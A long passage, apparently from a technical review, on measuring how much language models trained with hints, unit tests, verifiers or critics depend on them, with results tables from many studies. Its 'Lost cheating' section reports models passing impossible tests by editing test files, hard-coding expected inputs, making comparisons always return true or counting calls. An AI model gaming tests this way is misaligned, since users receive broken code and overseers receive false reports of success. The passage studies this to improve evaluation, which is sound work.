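Other shapes are easier to interpret. If the two curves fall in parallel, training has probably not changed how much the model needs the hint. A flat curve means the model doesn't need the hint if the curve is high, or can't use it if the curve is near zero.

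Curves for single problems are much less regular than averaged curves. *Hint Tuning* (2026) gives a model increasing amounts of worked reasoning, and on 68–75% of problems the model switches back and forth between success and failure as the hint gets longer. Extra steps can distract the model, and a few key steps matter more than length. Evaluators should therefore not read much into a small bump in the curve. Where they know the key steps, they can remove those one at a time instead of cutting the hint by length. In *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter*, a stronger model scored every step of each solution for importance, and typically only one to three steps stood out.

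The same problems should appear at every step of the curve. *AhaBench* (2026) shows how to compare scores when that isn't possible. In this benchmark, an agent works through a series of puzzles, keeping the ones it has solved, while the hints get shorter and then stop. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored about 86 on the first two puzzles, 60.8 with a short hint and 37.1 with none. Because the puzzles also changed, each score has to be compared with the model's "cold" score, which is its score on the same puzzle without a hint or the earlier puzzles. On average, the model scored 50.1 points above its cold scores with hints and 12.6 points above them without hints, so it had learned something from the earlier puzzles, but much less than the hinted scores suggested.

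Developers can also run small removal tests during training. *Harness Annealing* (2026) trains agents with less and less outside support and tests each checkpoint with one level less support than it had in training. *Teach to Learn* (2026) counts the problems that the model never, sometimes or always solves without a hint. Either test would reveal a dependence on support while the developer can still change the training.

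### Whether training already withdrew the hints

Some methods withdraw hints during training, so that the model finishes by practising on problems without them. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* compares this with keeping the hints fixed. On six mathematics benchmarks without hints, the starting model averaged 55.5%, the model trained with fixed hints 60.8%, and the model whose hints were gradually withdrawn 62.6%. The paper attributes the 1.8-point difference between the two trained models to over-reliance on fixed hints, which is plausible, but even the fixed-hint model scored 5.3 points above the starting model.

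Keeping the share of prompts with hints fixed had a worse effect in *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026), where a model learned to score translations of social media posts. When 80% of prompts included hints throughout, training collapsed after about 400 steps. Steadily reducing the share to zero over the first 400 steps avoided the collapse.

Removing hints during training can also give worse results than keeping them. In *ARC* (2026), models received strategy instructions during training but not afterwards. Keeping the instructions throughout training gave the best results, removing them gradually came second, and dropping them at random from 20% of prompts came last. A developer therefore can't infer whether a model depends on hints from whether they were withdrawn during training.

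### A full experiment with learned hints

Xia and colleagues trained a reasoner, which solves problems, together with a hinter, which writes hints for it. When all eight of the reasoner's attempts at a problem fail, the hinter receives the problem, one failed attempt and the reference solution, and generates four hints. The reasoner then makes eight new attempts with each hint. The hinter's reward is the chance of a mixed group, from the formula above, multiplied by a transfer term. This term shrinks as hint reliance grows, meaning that correct solutions become less probable without the hint.

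The transfer term changed the kind of hint the hinter wrote. For a problem about the path of an intersection point, the hinter with the term wrote an 18-word suggestion to introduce a parameter and then eliminate it, and one attempt in eight succeeded. Without the term, the hinter set up the coordinates and equations in 108 words, and three attempts in eight succeeded.

Some of the shorter hints contain more than strategy. In a problem that asks for the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, the hint mentions a result "just above 25", and the diagonal is exactly 25. The method is supposed to reject hints that leak the answer, but it kept this one, so it is worth reading a sample of hints before relying on their labels.

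Xia and colleagues used 15,000 mathematics problems of widely varying difficulty and two reasoners, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They never used the hinter at evaluation, so the table gives average percentage accuracy without hints on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 37.8 | 17.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 41.1 | 21.9 |
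| LUFFY (another model's solutions mixed in) | 41.7 | 14.7 |
| Scaf-GRPO (hints from a stronger model) | 41.0 | 21.5 |
| SAGE (hints the model writes for itself) | 42.3 | 23.9 |
| Learned hints, no transfer term | 42.7 | 23.7 |
| Learned hints, with transfer term | 44.2 | 24.6 |

Ordinary training serves here as the matched control. Against it, learned hints with the transfer term have a forgone gain of −3.1 points for Qwen and −2.7 for Llama, so a user who supplies no hints is better off with the hint-trained model. The match is only approximate because a step of hint training took about 2.6 times as long as a step of ordinary training for Qwen and 3.8 times as long for Llama. With that extra time, ordinary training might have closed some of the gap.

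Xia and colleagues took the scores for ordinary training, LUFFY, Scaf-GRPO and SAGE from Liao and colleagues' paper, so small differences between their own method and these could reflect differences between the two sets of runs. The comparison with and without the transfer term is more reliable, because Xia and colleagues ran both versions themselves. They tested each reasoner every 50 steps and reported whichever of about ten checkpoints had the best benchmark accuracy, which makes scores look somewhat better than they would on new problems. Liao and colleagues chose their checkpoints the same way, so this probably affects the absolute scores more than the ranking.

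The main omission for a removal test is benchmark scores with hints. Xia and colleagues report none, so nobody can compute a removal gap or added dependence. The Qwen model that scored 44.2% without hints might score 50% or 80% with them.

LUFFY is the only method in the table that left a model below its starting level. It replaces one of the model's own attempts at each problem with a correct solution by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Llama finished 3.1 points below its starting score and 7.2 points below its score after ordinary training. The model was trained to imitate the solution but never received it as input, so the fall isn't due to dependence on a hint. Liao and colleagues attribute it to unstable training, caused by the mismatch between DeepSeek-R1's solutions and the text the smaller model would produce itself.

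The harm also varies by model. LUFFY helped Qwen2.5-7B in the table, but Liao and colleagues found that it lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 65.8% to 60.6%. Wang and colleagues found that it raised the score of a different Llama model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 3.7% to 11.9%, slightly more than ordinary training did. An evaluator who sees a low score without hints should therefore check whether the model was also trained to imitate another model's solutions.

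### Self-written hints, strategy hints and partial solutions

In SAGE, Liao and colleagues' method, the model reads the reference solution and writes its own hints at three levels of detail. It first tries each problem without a hint and moves up a level only when every attempt fails. Qwen3-4B trained this way scored 70.0% when tested without hints, compared with 68.7% after ordinary training.

Liao and colleagues also tested whether training with more detailed hints makes a model worse at solving problems without them. They trained Qwen3-4B on 4,500 very hard problems, keeping the level of hint detail fixed in each run, and evaluated it without hints. The model averaged 53.3% before training and 54.1% after training without hints. After training with fresh self-written hints, it averaged 56.7% at the least detailed level, 56.4% at the middle level and 57.1% at the most detailed. This suggests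 that detailed hints did not seriously damage unaided performance, but the test covered only one model in fairly short runs, and none of the hints gave the final answer.

HINT, a method from Wang and colleagues, uses only strategy hints, each a single sentence written by a larger model. They argue that partial solutions teach a model to finish solutions someone else has started. In their experiments, training with partial solutions made the reward rise quickly while test accuracy on competition problems stalled. The model earned that reward with hints in its input, so a developer's training curve measures performance with hints and can't replace a test without them.

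In Wang and colleagues' tests without hints, Qwen2.5-7B scored 28.4% before training and 39.9% after ordinary training. BREAD, a method that uses partial solutions, also brought it to 39.9%, while HINT brought it to 42.9%. Partial solutions therefore worked no better or worse than ordinary training for this model.

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a model on hard problems both with and without guidance. The guided prompts included the opening of a human-written solution and told the model to build on it. The trained model solved more of the hard problems unaided than a model trained the ordinary way, and its accuracy on competition benchmarks rose from 48% to as much as 58%. Qu and colleagues think the skill carries over because the model learns to backtrack and reconsider the guidance, which brings it to points it could also reach alone. Practice on the unguided versions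 probably helps too.

SAGE and HINT also update the model differently after a successful attempt with a hint. SAGE makes the solution more probable given the question and the hint, while HINT makes it more probable given the question alone. HINT's update matches what users send, but when Liao and colleagues tried a similar update in their own method, accuracy without hints fell from 59.2% to 56.5%. They attribute this to instability, since the model would rarely have written those solutions from the question alone. Wang and colleagues address this by giving unstable updates less weight. Neither design is reliable enough for a developer to skip testing without hints.

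### When the hint is a teacher's reasoning

EKLAV uses ordinary supervised training instead of reinforcement learning. Its tasks involve reranking, which means sorting passages or tables by relevance to a question. During training, the student model's input includes a teacher's reasoning, but the training objective covers only the final answer. At evaluation, the input omits the teacher's text and the wording that introduced it, and the student generates its own reasoning.

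Singh and colleagues compared EKLAV with training students to reproduce the teacher's reasoning. On passages, EKLAV scored 2.2 to 3.1 points higher on a 100-point ranking scale for all four models they tried. On tables, they also trained a student on answers alone, which is close to a matched control. EKLAV beat this student by an average of 5.5 points across four benchmarks outside the training data, but the difference was 17.8 points on one benchmark and between 0.5 and 2.0 on the other three.

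The teacher's full reasoning usually ends by stating the answer, so a student could do well in training by copying that answer. High accuracy in training would then not be evidence of reasoning. Singh and colleagues therefore rely on scores measured without the teacher's text. They write that even these scores measure performance "without proving that the teacher's reasoning procedure has been internalized".

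The paper's results support that caution. Part of EKLAV's advantage over students that copied the teacher's reasoning came from format. On one table benchmark, the scoring program could not read 14.5% of the copying students' outputs and scored them zero, compared with 0.1% for EKLAV. EKLAV's students also reasoned differently, typically first stating a verdict 85% of the way through their reasoning, compared with 37% for the copying students. They seem to have learned something useful from the teacher's reasoning without adopting its procedure.

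The benefit did not extend to mathematics. In an exploratory set of 29 comparisons, EKLAV had lower pass@1 in 23, with an average loss of 5.9 points. A good result without hints on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence about how a model will perform without them on another.

### Benchmarks with guided and unguided versions

Some benchmarks can be run with or without hints. Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, has optional subtask guidance, which splits each challenge into smaller questions that lead to the final answer. Irregular, a company that tests models' security skills, reports in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that the best scores without this guidance rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. These scores show that newer models do much better unaided, but not how much any of them depends on guidance.

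Measuring a removal gap would require guided and unguided runs of the same model. Both runs should count only the final answer, because only the guided version gives credit for the smaller questions. The guided version may also give the model more turns, so the evaluator has to match the number of turns or report the difference. If a model already solves 82% of challenges unguided, the gap can't exceed 18 percentage points.

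## Removing tests and execution results

An evaluator can usually delete a hint from a prompt without changing the task. This is harder with tests, because a test suite that a model can read and run helps it in four ways. Suppose a user asks for a function that finds the median of a list, and the project contains one unit test, `assert median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2.5`.

The test adds to the specification by fixing the function's name, showing that the function takes a list, and requiring it to average the middle two values when the list has an even number of them. If the model's program returns 2, the test runner can produce an error message with the expected and actual values. The model can use a passing test as a signal to stop. It could also cheat on the test by editing it, or by adding a line to the program that returns 2.5 for exactly this list.

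Deleting the tests removes all four at once, so the resulting gap doesn't show which one the model relied on. The distinction matters because a user can make up for a missing specification by writing a clearer request, but can't easily supply error messages. If the model scored well with tests partly by cheating, losing that part of the score doesn't hurt the user.

### Partial removals

An evaluator can take away some of this help and leave the rest.

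| What the evaluator does | Specification | Error messages | Signal to stop | Target for cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the test files read-only | Stays | Stay | Stays | The model can't edit tests but can still write code for specific cases |
| Returns only pass or fail | Stays | Go | Stays | Stays |
| Returns sham results | Stays | Carry no information | Stays if a real pass still ends the conversation | Stays |
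| Allows one submission | Stays | Go | Goes | Stays |
| Hides the test files | Mostly goes | Stay if the runner still reports failures | Stays if the runner still reports passes | Mostly goes |

To measure the value of error messages, the evaluator gives one arm full results and the other only a pass or fail, keeping the test files visible and the number of submissions equal. To measure the value of the tests as a specification, the evaluator allows each arm one submission and hides the test files from one of them. To measure the value of the stop signal, the evaluator gives both arms pass-or-fail verdicts for the same number of rounds. One arm's final answer is the first program that passes, and the other's is always its last program.

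These conditions can fail when the agent has a command line. If the agent can read the test files, it can run them itself and see the full results, even when the official runner reports only pass or fail. The evaluator then has to hide the files too, or stop the agent from executing code.

The content of a failure message can greatly affect how many mistakes a model repairs. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave coding agents one chance to repair work that had failed hidden tests. When told only that verification had failed, the agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their failures, depending on the model. When also told which test had failed, they fixed between a quarter and a half. A model used in a product that reports only pass or fail therefore needs to be tested with that feedback, because scores with full error messages would overstate how well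 it repairs its mistakes.

### RLEF and random feedback

RLEF, Gehring and colleagues' 2024 method, is an early design that separates several of these effects. They trained the 8B and 70B Llama 3.1 models on competitive programming problems. Each problem has public tests and private tests, and the private tests are hidden from the model. The model gets up to three attempts and sees any public-test failures after each one. The reward is 1 if the final program passes all public and private tests and −1 if it fails any, with a small penalty for a response that contains no valid code.

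The model can't earn reward by copying expected outputs from an error message, because the private tests are kept out of the conversation. Removing feedback also leaves most of the specification in place, since the problem text already includes the public tests as examples. If performance drops without feedback, a vaguer task is therefore unlikely to be the cause.

Gehring and colleagues also trained a version on single attempts, which is the matched control. The table shows the formulas for the four-score design applied to their results, in percentages and percentage points. "With" means up to three attempts with test results, and "without" means one solution selected from three independent attempts.

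| Model and problem set | Start, with / without | Trained, with / without | Control, without | Removal gap | Added dependence | Forgone gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, validation | 8.9 / 9.4 | 17.2 / 16.2 | 10.3 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −5.9 |
| 8B, test | 10.5 / 11.6 | 16.0 / 9.5 | 9.9 | 6.5 | 7.6 | 0.4 |
| 70B, validation | 25.9 / 25.6 | 37.5 / 25.8 | 28.3 | 11.7 | 11.4 | 2.5 |
| 70B, test | 27.5 / 25.9 | 40.1 / 30.3 | 27.3 | 9.8 | 8.2 | −3.0 |

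Added dependence is positive in every row, in both points and log-odds, so both models improved more with test results than without them. It is much less clear whether training harmed unaided performance. The 8B model fell 2.1 points below its starting score on the 165 test problems but rose 6.8 points on the 117 validation problems. For both models, the forgone gain changes sign between the two sets. The test set is the fairer guide because the developers used the validation set to choose which checkpoint to keep, but a drop of 2.1 points there is only three or four problems.

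The "without" scores may also slightly overstate how well the models do without tests. Gehring and colleagues describe using the public tests to select a final solution. If the tests guided the choice among the three independent programs, a user with no tests would do somewhat worse.

The changes were small on two easier benchmarks that the models had not trained on. The 8B model's score without test results rose from 65.3% to 67.5% on HumanEval+ and fell from 58.3% to 57.0% on MBPP+. The 70B model improved on both.

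Gehring and colleagues tested whether the trained models used the content of the test results by replacing those results with random feedback. They took an incorrect program for a different problem, ran it on that problem's public tests, and showed the model the failures. For example, a model working on a median function might receive a failure report about shortest paths. With either kind of feedback, the conversation ended as soon as the model's own program passed the real public tests, so only the content of the messages differed.

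With real feedback, the 8B and 70B models scored 16.0% and 40.1% on the test problems, and their pass@1 kept rising when they had more turns. With random feedback, the models repaired far fewer of their errors and their pass@1 was lower, by a margin that grew with the number of turns. Pass@10 fell only slightly. Gehring and colleagues infer that, with random feedback, the models produce a series of varied programs, one of which may be right. Real feedback makes them reach a right one more reliably. A model that gets useless messages therefore keeps part of the benefit of a feedback loop, because it can still write several different programs and stop at one that passes.

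This tests whether a model reads its error messages, but it doesn't measure what users without tests will get, because it keeps the real stop signal, which those users won't have. Random failures may also mislead a model into abandoning a program that was nearly right, which could explain some of the drop in pass@1. An evaluator can check this by adding an arm in which the message is only "Give it another try".

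Gehring and colleagues used that message when training the 8B model with three attempts per problem, no test results and no early end to the conversation. The model scored 10.9% on the test problems, compared with 16.0% after training with feedback and 10.5% before any training. The 5.1-point difference is the combined effect of removing the error messages and the stop signal.

### First attempts after multi-turn training

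*MURPHY* (Ekbote, Lingam et al., 2025) uses a training rule that could easily encourage careless first drafts. The model writes eight programs for a problem. For each one that fails, it receives the test results and writes eight revisions. The failed program then gets its own score or the best score among its revisions, whichever is higher. A failed program with one successful revision therefore earns as much credit as a program that was right the first time.

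Performance on first attempts nevertheless remained good. The table gives pass@1, in percent, for a single attempt without test results. Ordinary training here means reinforcement learning on single attempts with 72 programs per problem. MURPHY can generate the same number, so ordinary training is a reasonable matched control.

| Model and benchmark | Start | Ordinary training | MURPHY |
|---|---|---|---|
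| Qwen3-1.7B, HumanEval | 74.2 | 77.4 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MBPP | 43.5 | 45.9 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, BigCodeBench-Hard | 7.2 | 10.6 | 7.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HumanEval | 37.2 | 41.3 | 45.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B, MBPP | 19.9 | 32.9 | 29.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B, BigCodeBench-Hard | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

Without test feedback, training with MURPHY lowered the model's score in only one of six cases, by 0.2 points. It did better than ordinary training in three cases and worse in the other three, by up to 3.6 points. With three rounds of test feedback, MURPHY beat ordinary training in five of the six cases, by up to 8.5 points. The MURPHY model is therefore usually the better choice for a user with tests, but a user without them has no clear reason to prefer either model.

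A later version of *MURPHY* (2025) uses single-attempt accuracy mainly to check that multi-turn training has not done serious damage. It also shows how sensitive the balance between single-attempt and multi-turn accuracy is to details of training. When the developers trained Qwen3-1.7B on only half of the generated programs, chosen for the contrast in their scores, its single-attempt accuracy rose by 2.7 points on HumanEval and 1.0 on MBPP, but its accuracy after three rounds fell by 2.3 and 2.1 points. Some of these differences are no larger than the spread between evaluation runs.

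Longer conversations seem to carry more risk. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on programming problems with up to ten turns, in each of which the model submits a complete program and sees the unit test results. They then restricted the number of turns and told the model the limit in its prompt. The scores are pass@8, in percent, with each conversation counting as one attempt.

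| Model | Training | 25% of the turns | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 34.0 | 43.5 | 47.3 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Always ten turns | 29.2 | 48.0 | 56.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Varying limits | 38.1 | 54.3 | 60.5 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 42.8 | 51.6 | 54.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Always ten turns | 31.5 | 54.5 | 60.8 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Varying limits | 45.5 | 59.8 | 64.6 | 66.8 |

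With all ten turns, standard training improved the 8B model by 9.7 points. With only a quarter of those turns, the same model did 11.3 points worse than before training. Zhu and colleagues found that scores dropped at the tightest limit for both model sizes under all three training algorithms they tried. A single correct program is enough to solve any of these problems, so the drop didn't happen because the task became impossible in so few turns.

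Zhu and colleagues gave the 4B model the same partial conversations before and after training and compared the next program each version wrote. The trained version wrote the better program in only 46.8% of cases, but in 67.3% when the conversation contained a deliberately damaged program. Training had made the model better at recovering from errors without making its programs better in general. During training, the reward for whole conversations rose by 0.331, while the average share of unit tests that a single program passed fell by 0.097.

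Zhu and colleagues fixed the drop on first attempts with BudgetMix, their version with varying limits. It gives each training problem a random limit between one and ten turns and keeps the same reward as before. Both models then beat their starting scores at every limit and lost nothing at ten turns. A developer who finds a similar drop may be able to fix it by including some single-turn problems in training.

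These scores don't show what a user without tests would get from one submission, because even the tightest limit in the table allows two or three programs, and pass@8 gives the model eight conversations. MURPHY avoided a similar fall, possibly because its training conversations had two rounds instead of ten, which left less room to postpone getting the program right. The two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

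### Lost cheating

A model that loses access to tests also loses the ability to pass them dishonestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures this kind of cheating with tasks that have no honest solution. It takes problems from two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, and changes the tests so that they contradict the written description. For instance, a test might require a function that checks for prime numbers to return false for 7. The model is told to follow the description and not to modify the tests, so any pass must come from cheating.

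OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong, but only 2.9% of the corresponding LiveCodeBench tasks. SWE-bench uses real software projects with many files, and LiveCodeBench uses short self-contained problems. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code for the exact inputs in the tests, made the comparison operator always return true, or counted calls to a function so that it could return different outputs for the same input.

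Zhong and colleagues then varied the models' access to the tests on SWE-bench. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero but lowered scores on the ordinary, solvable tasks. Read-only access restored those scores and prevented models from cheating by editing the tests. This worked particularly well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mostly by changing test files. Models could still cheat by writing code for specific inputs or overloading operators.

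The recovery with read-only files suggests that models were not ordinarily passing by editing tests. It doesn't show how much of the drop with hidden tests came from losing the specification, the error messages or the chance to cheat in other ways, because hiding the files affects all three.

When the models could submit several times and see which tests failed, their average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and their cheating rate on tasks with contradictory tests rose from 33% to 38%. Some of the three-point rise on ordinary tasks could therefore come from cheating. An evaluator can't correct for this by subtracting the rise in cheating, because cheating is the only way to pass a task with contradictory tests, and models probably cheat less when an honest solution exists.

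This is another reason to score both arms on tests the model never saw. Suppose a model passes the project's tests on 80% of tasks when it can see them and 62% when it can't. On a separate set of tests, it passes 70% and 60%. The gap is 18 points on the project's tests and 10 on the separate set. The other 8 points come from programs that fit the visible tests without solving the task. Some of these programs may be deliberate cheating and others may be genuine attempts with a bug that the visible tests missed, but neither kind is much use to the user.

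The separate tests must stay out of the feedback. In one experiment, Gehring and colleagues showed their models failures from a larger set that included private tests. The 70B model's validation score rose from 37.5% to 40.4%, while the 8B model's test score fell from 16.0% to 14.4%. Their design normally uses private tests for scoring, so the 70B model's gain could partly reflect expected outputs it had already seen. An evaluator should also restore the original test files before scoring, in case the model edited them.

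Instructions about tests need to be the same in both arms wherever they still make sense. If an evaluator removes the tests and also rewrites the instructions, the gap between the arms includes the effect of both changes. Prompt wording alone can have a large effect. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% by changing the prompt. The loosest prompt asked the model to follow the specification and pass all tests, while the strictest told it to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. Adding an option to stop and ask for human help also reduced GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, though it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

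### When hidden tests make the task vaguer

A model can also score worse without tests because the request leaves out something the tests require. If the user asks for "a function that finds the median" and the hidden test calls `median`, a correct function named `find_median` fails, even though the model has the skill and the user would probably be happy with the result. Using the wrong rule for even-length lists is more serious, because the program could give the user wrong answers.

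Cuadron and Gupta faced this problem when they built their benchmark from 5,600 requests in the histories of 140 open-source projects. For each request, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a specification from the tests that the original developers had added. The agents saw the specification but never the tests, so omitting a necessary detail from it would have made them look less capable than they were.

Cuadron and Gupta checked in two ways whether the specifications left out behaviour that the tests required. First, two models attempted every specification without seeing the tests, and between them solved 78%. Cuadron and Gupta examined the rest for missing requirements, rewriting some specifications and keeping others as hard but fair. Then models from three different families compared every specification with its hidden tests, and the text was revised until all three accepted it.

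The same precaution works in a removal test. Before hiding the tests, the evaluator lists every name, argument, return type and convention they require, and adds this list to the prompt in both arms. A third arm, with hidden tests and only the user's original request, measures the effect of the missing details. In a hypothetical case, a model scores 80% with visible tests, 70% with hidden tests and the list, and 55% with hidden tests and the original request. Of the 25-point gap, 15 points come from the vaguer task. The evaluator should then read some of the failures, because a scorer that accepts any sensible function name might recover many of those points.

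Even with careful specifications, agents that aren't told whether their code is correct can fail more often over a long project. Cuadron and Gupta arranged requests into chains of 20, with each request building on the code the agent left from the previous one. On average, the ten agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of chains. A request that started from code with an undetected mistake failed about twice as often as one that started from working code. The agents' own tests barely lowered the chance of an undetected mistake, and models asked to judge whether a finished implementation was correct were right 53% of the time.

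A single message that verification had failed, followed by one repair, raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. However, the share of chains in which a previously passing test failed also rose, by 3 to 9 percentage points. These experiments compare conditions for existing models, so they measure how useful a verdict is, not whether training made a model depend on it. They do show that a removal test on isolated tasks can understate what users lose. If customers will give an agent one request after another without checking the results, the removal test should also use a series of requests with no checks in between.

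### Changing the kind of feedback

Many users can give a model some feedback, though not the kind it had in training. *ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for this situation, built from 1,140 Python problems. Models always receive compiler errors. They may also receive results from some or all of the tests, and comments from a simulated novice or expert. GPT-4o writes the comments, and it sees the correct solution when writing as the expert.

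The score depends on how quickly the model succeeds within ten turns. A correct program earns 100 on the first turn, 50 on the second, 33 on the third, and so on. The table shows average scores for five models, all from 2024 or earlier.

| Model | No feedback | Compiler errors | Compiler errors and some tests | Compiler errors and all tests | Compiler errors and expert comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
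| GPT-4 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 52.1 | 56.1 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.0 | 48.0 | 51.8 | 54.8 | 62.4 |
| GPT-4o | 50.8 | 50.8 | 55.0 | 57.9 | 63.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.4 | 45.4 | 49.9 | 53.4 | 60.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 41.6 | 41.6 | 43.4 | 43.6 | 58.6 |

Compiler errors alone made no difference to any of the five models, so removing them would not change the scores. Test results helped, and they changed the ranking. GPT-4 trailed GPT-4 Turbo by 2 points without feedback but led by 1.3 points with all the tests. A company whose users have no tests would have chosen the wrong one of the two if it had relied on the scores with tests.

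DeepSeek-Coder gained only 2 points from full test results but 17 from expert comments. It improved from 43.6 to 48.0 when a simulated novice added comments to the full test results, even though such comments often just restate the errors. GPT-4 gained only 0.3 points from the same addition. DeepSeek-Coder therefore seems to have gained little from test results because it reads test output poorly.

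The scoring rule gives credit for the first correct program, but users without a full test suite may not recognise that program as correct, so these scores are probably higher than those users would get.

Han and colleagues also found that models trained on one combination of feedback types can struggle to use others. A coding model trained on detailed test failures might do well with them, reasonably well with no feedback, and badly with a user's comment that "it crashes on empty lists". An evaluator who compared only full test results and no feedback would miss that last case. If users will mostly report problems in their own words, the evaluator should also test the model with comments like theirs.

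## Removing verifiers and critics

Unit tests are one kind of verifier. A model may also have trained with a program that checks its answers against the correct ones, a proof checker, or a critic, which is a second model that comments on its work. When the verdict is "correct", the model can stop. A verifier can also choose among several finished attempts, and a critique can identify what is wrong with an attempt, as error messages from tests do for code.

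A user without a verifier loses its selection, critiques and stop signal, but a developer can replace some of these. Voting partly replaces selection, and the model can write its own critiques. The stop signal is harder to replace because without it the model has to judge whether its own answer is right. As with tests, an evaluator learns more by removing the three one at a time.

### Permission to stop

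Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly at the first attempt, and revision fixes 30% of its wrong answers. If a verifier stops the model whenever it is right, the model revises only its wrong answers, and its score rises to 72%. Without the verifier, it revises every answer. If revision also makes 20% of the right answers wrong, the 12 points gained are lost again, and the score stays at 60%. The model is equally good at revising in both cases, so the 12-point difference comes from the stop signal alone.

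More generally, let $p$ be first-attempt accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and $s$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The value of the stop signal is

$$\big[p + (1-p)f\big] - \big[p(1-s) + (1-p)f\big] = ps.$$

The fix rate cancels out of the gap, so the stop signal adds more accuracy when a model's first attempts are better. If training raises first-attempt accuracy from 60% to 80% and leaves the spoil rate at 20%, the signal adds 16 points instead of 12. This counts as 4 points of added dependence, although the model is no worse at revising. An evaluator should therefore report the spoil rate next to the gap, which only requires saving each answer before and after revision. In the original example, a second round at the same rates takes the model with the verifier to 80.4% and leaves the model without it at 60%.

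*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison with models of the time. Each model answered a question, then reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the researchers checked each answer against the correct one and ended the loop as soon as the model was right. In the other, the model kept or changed its answer based only on its own review. The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM8K (school maths word problems) and CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions).

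| Model and benchmark | First answer | Revised, with stop signal | Revised twice, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Without the stop signal, every score ended below the model's first answers, and the gains that earlier papers had reported disappeared.

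Even the gains with the stop signal may have little to do with reasoning. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a model that guessed at random among the options it hadn't tried would fix half of its wrong answers in two rounds. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached.

The wording of the review request also affected accuracy. Llama 2 70B scored 62.0% on GSM8K at first, and between 43.5% and 58.0% after one review with different wordings, so both arms need the same request. The results should also include first answers, because a product without a verifier doesn't have to ask for a review.

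*Ax-Prover* (2025) describes a system that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The model that writes the proofs can run the checker, but it sometimes stops before fixing every error or reaches its step limit. A separate verifier therefore compiles the final file and rejects any proof that contains an error or a placeholder for a missing step. If users won't have this final check, an evaluator should count how often the model presents an unfinished proof as complete.

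### Self-correction after training

Huang and colleagues only prompted their models to revise. Developers have since trained models to do it, with better results. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), Tie, Yuan and colleagues built a benchmark for self-correction by the model alone, with outside help and after fine-tuning. They found that self-correction methods can improve accuracy.

In *Self-Review Reinforcement Learning (SRRL) with Cross-Episode Memory and Policy Distillation* (2026), a model whose first answer fails writes a review of what went wrong, then answers again with the review in its input. Training improves the reviews and carries the resulting improvements over to the answers the model gives without a review. On GSM8K, both Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B reached higher final reward with SRRL than with ordinary RLVR.

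During this training, the model reviews only answers that have failed. It could therefore learn to treat any request for a review as a sign that the answer is wrong. Once the verifier is removed, it would then change right answers to wrong ones, which would show up in the spoil rate.

Training a model to revise can also improve its first attempts. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) trains a model to write code that reproduces a chart and then to revise the code. The first training stage focuses on revision by generating several revisions of one shared first program, but it also improved the first programs. A second stage trains writing and revising together.

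Song and colleagues identify a technical reason why training with good critiques may do little to improve a model's first attempts. Their method trains the model on answers it has revised after a critique. If each revised answer is compared with the average revised answer in its group, there is no update when the whole group is right. When critiques make revision succeed 95% of the time, this happens in about two thirds of groups of eight, even if the model's first attempts are still poor. Song and colleagues instead compare revised answers with the average first answer, so correct revisions keep producing updates until the first answers are correct too.

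The model trained to predict critiques can also critique its own answers at test time, which gives users a substitute for the missing critic. An evaluator can test the model with no critic, with its own critiques, and with the original critic.

### Choosing among attempts

Some AI products generate several answers and use a verifier to pick one. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the verifier can matter. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to predict the main product of a chemical reaction. The model first learned to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. It then trained on its own answers that a program had verified as correct, and finally on pairs of right and wrong answers (preference optimisation).

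They drew nine answers to each of 5,000 test questions. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Training so far | One answer | Most common of nine | At least one of nine right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 28.7 | 46.1 | 63.8 |
| All three stages | 41.6 | 54.0 | 67.9 |

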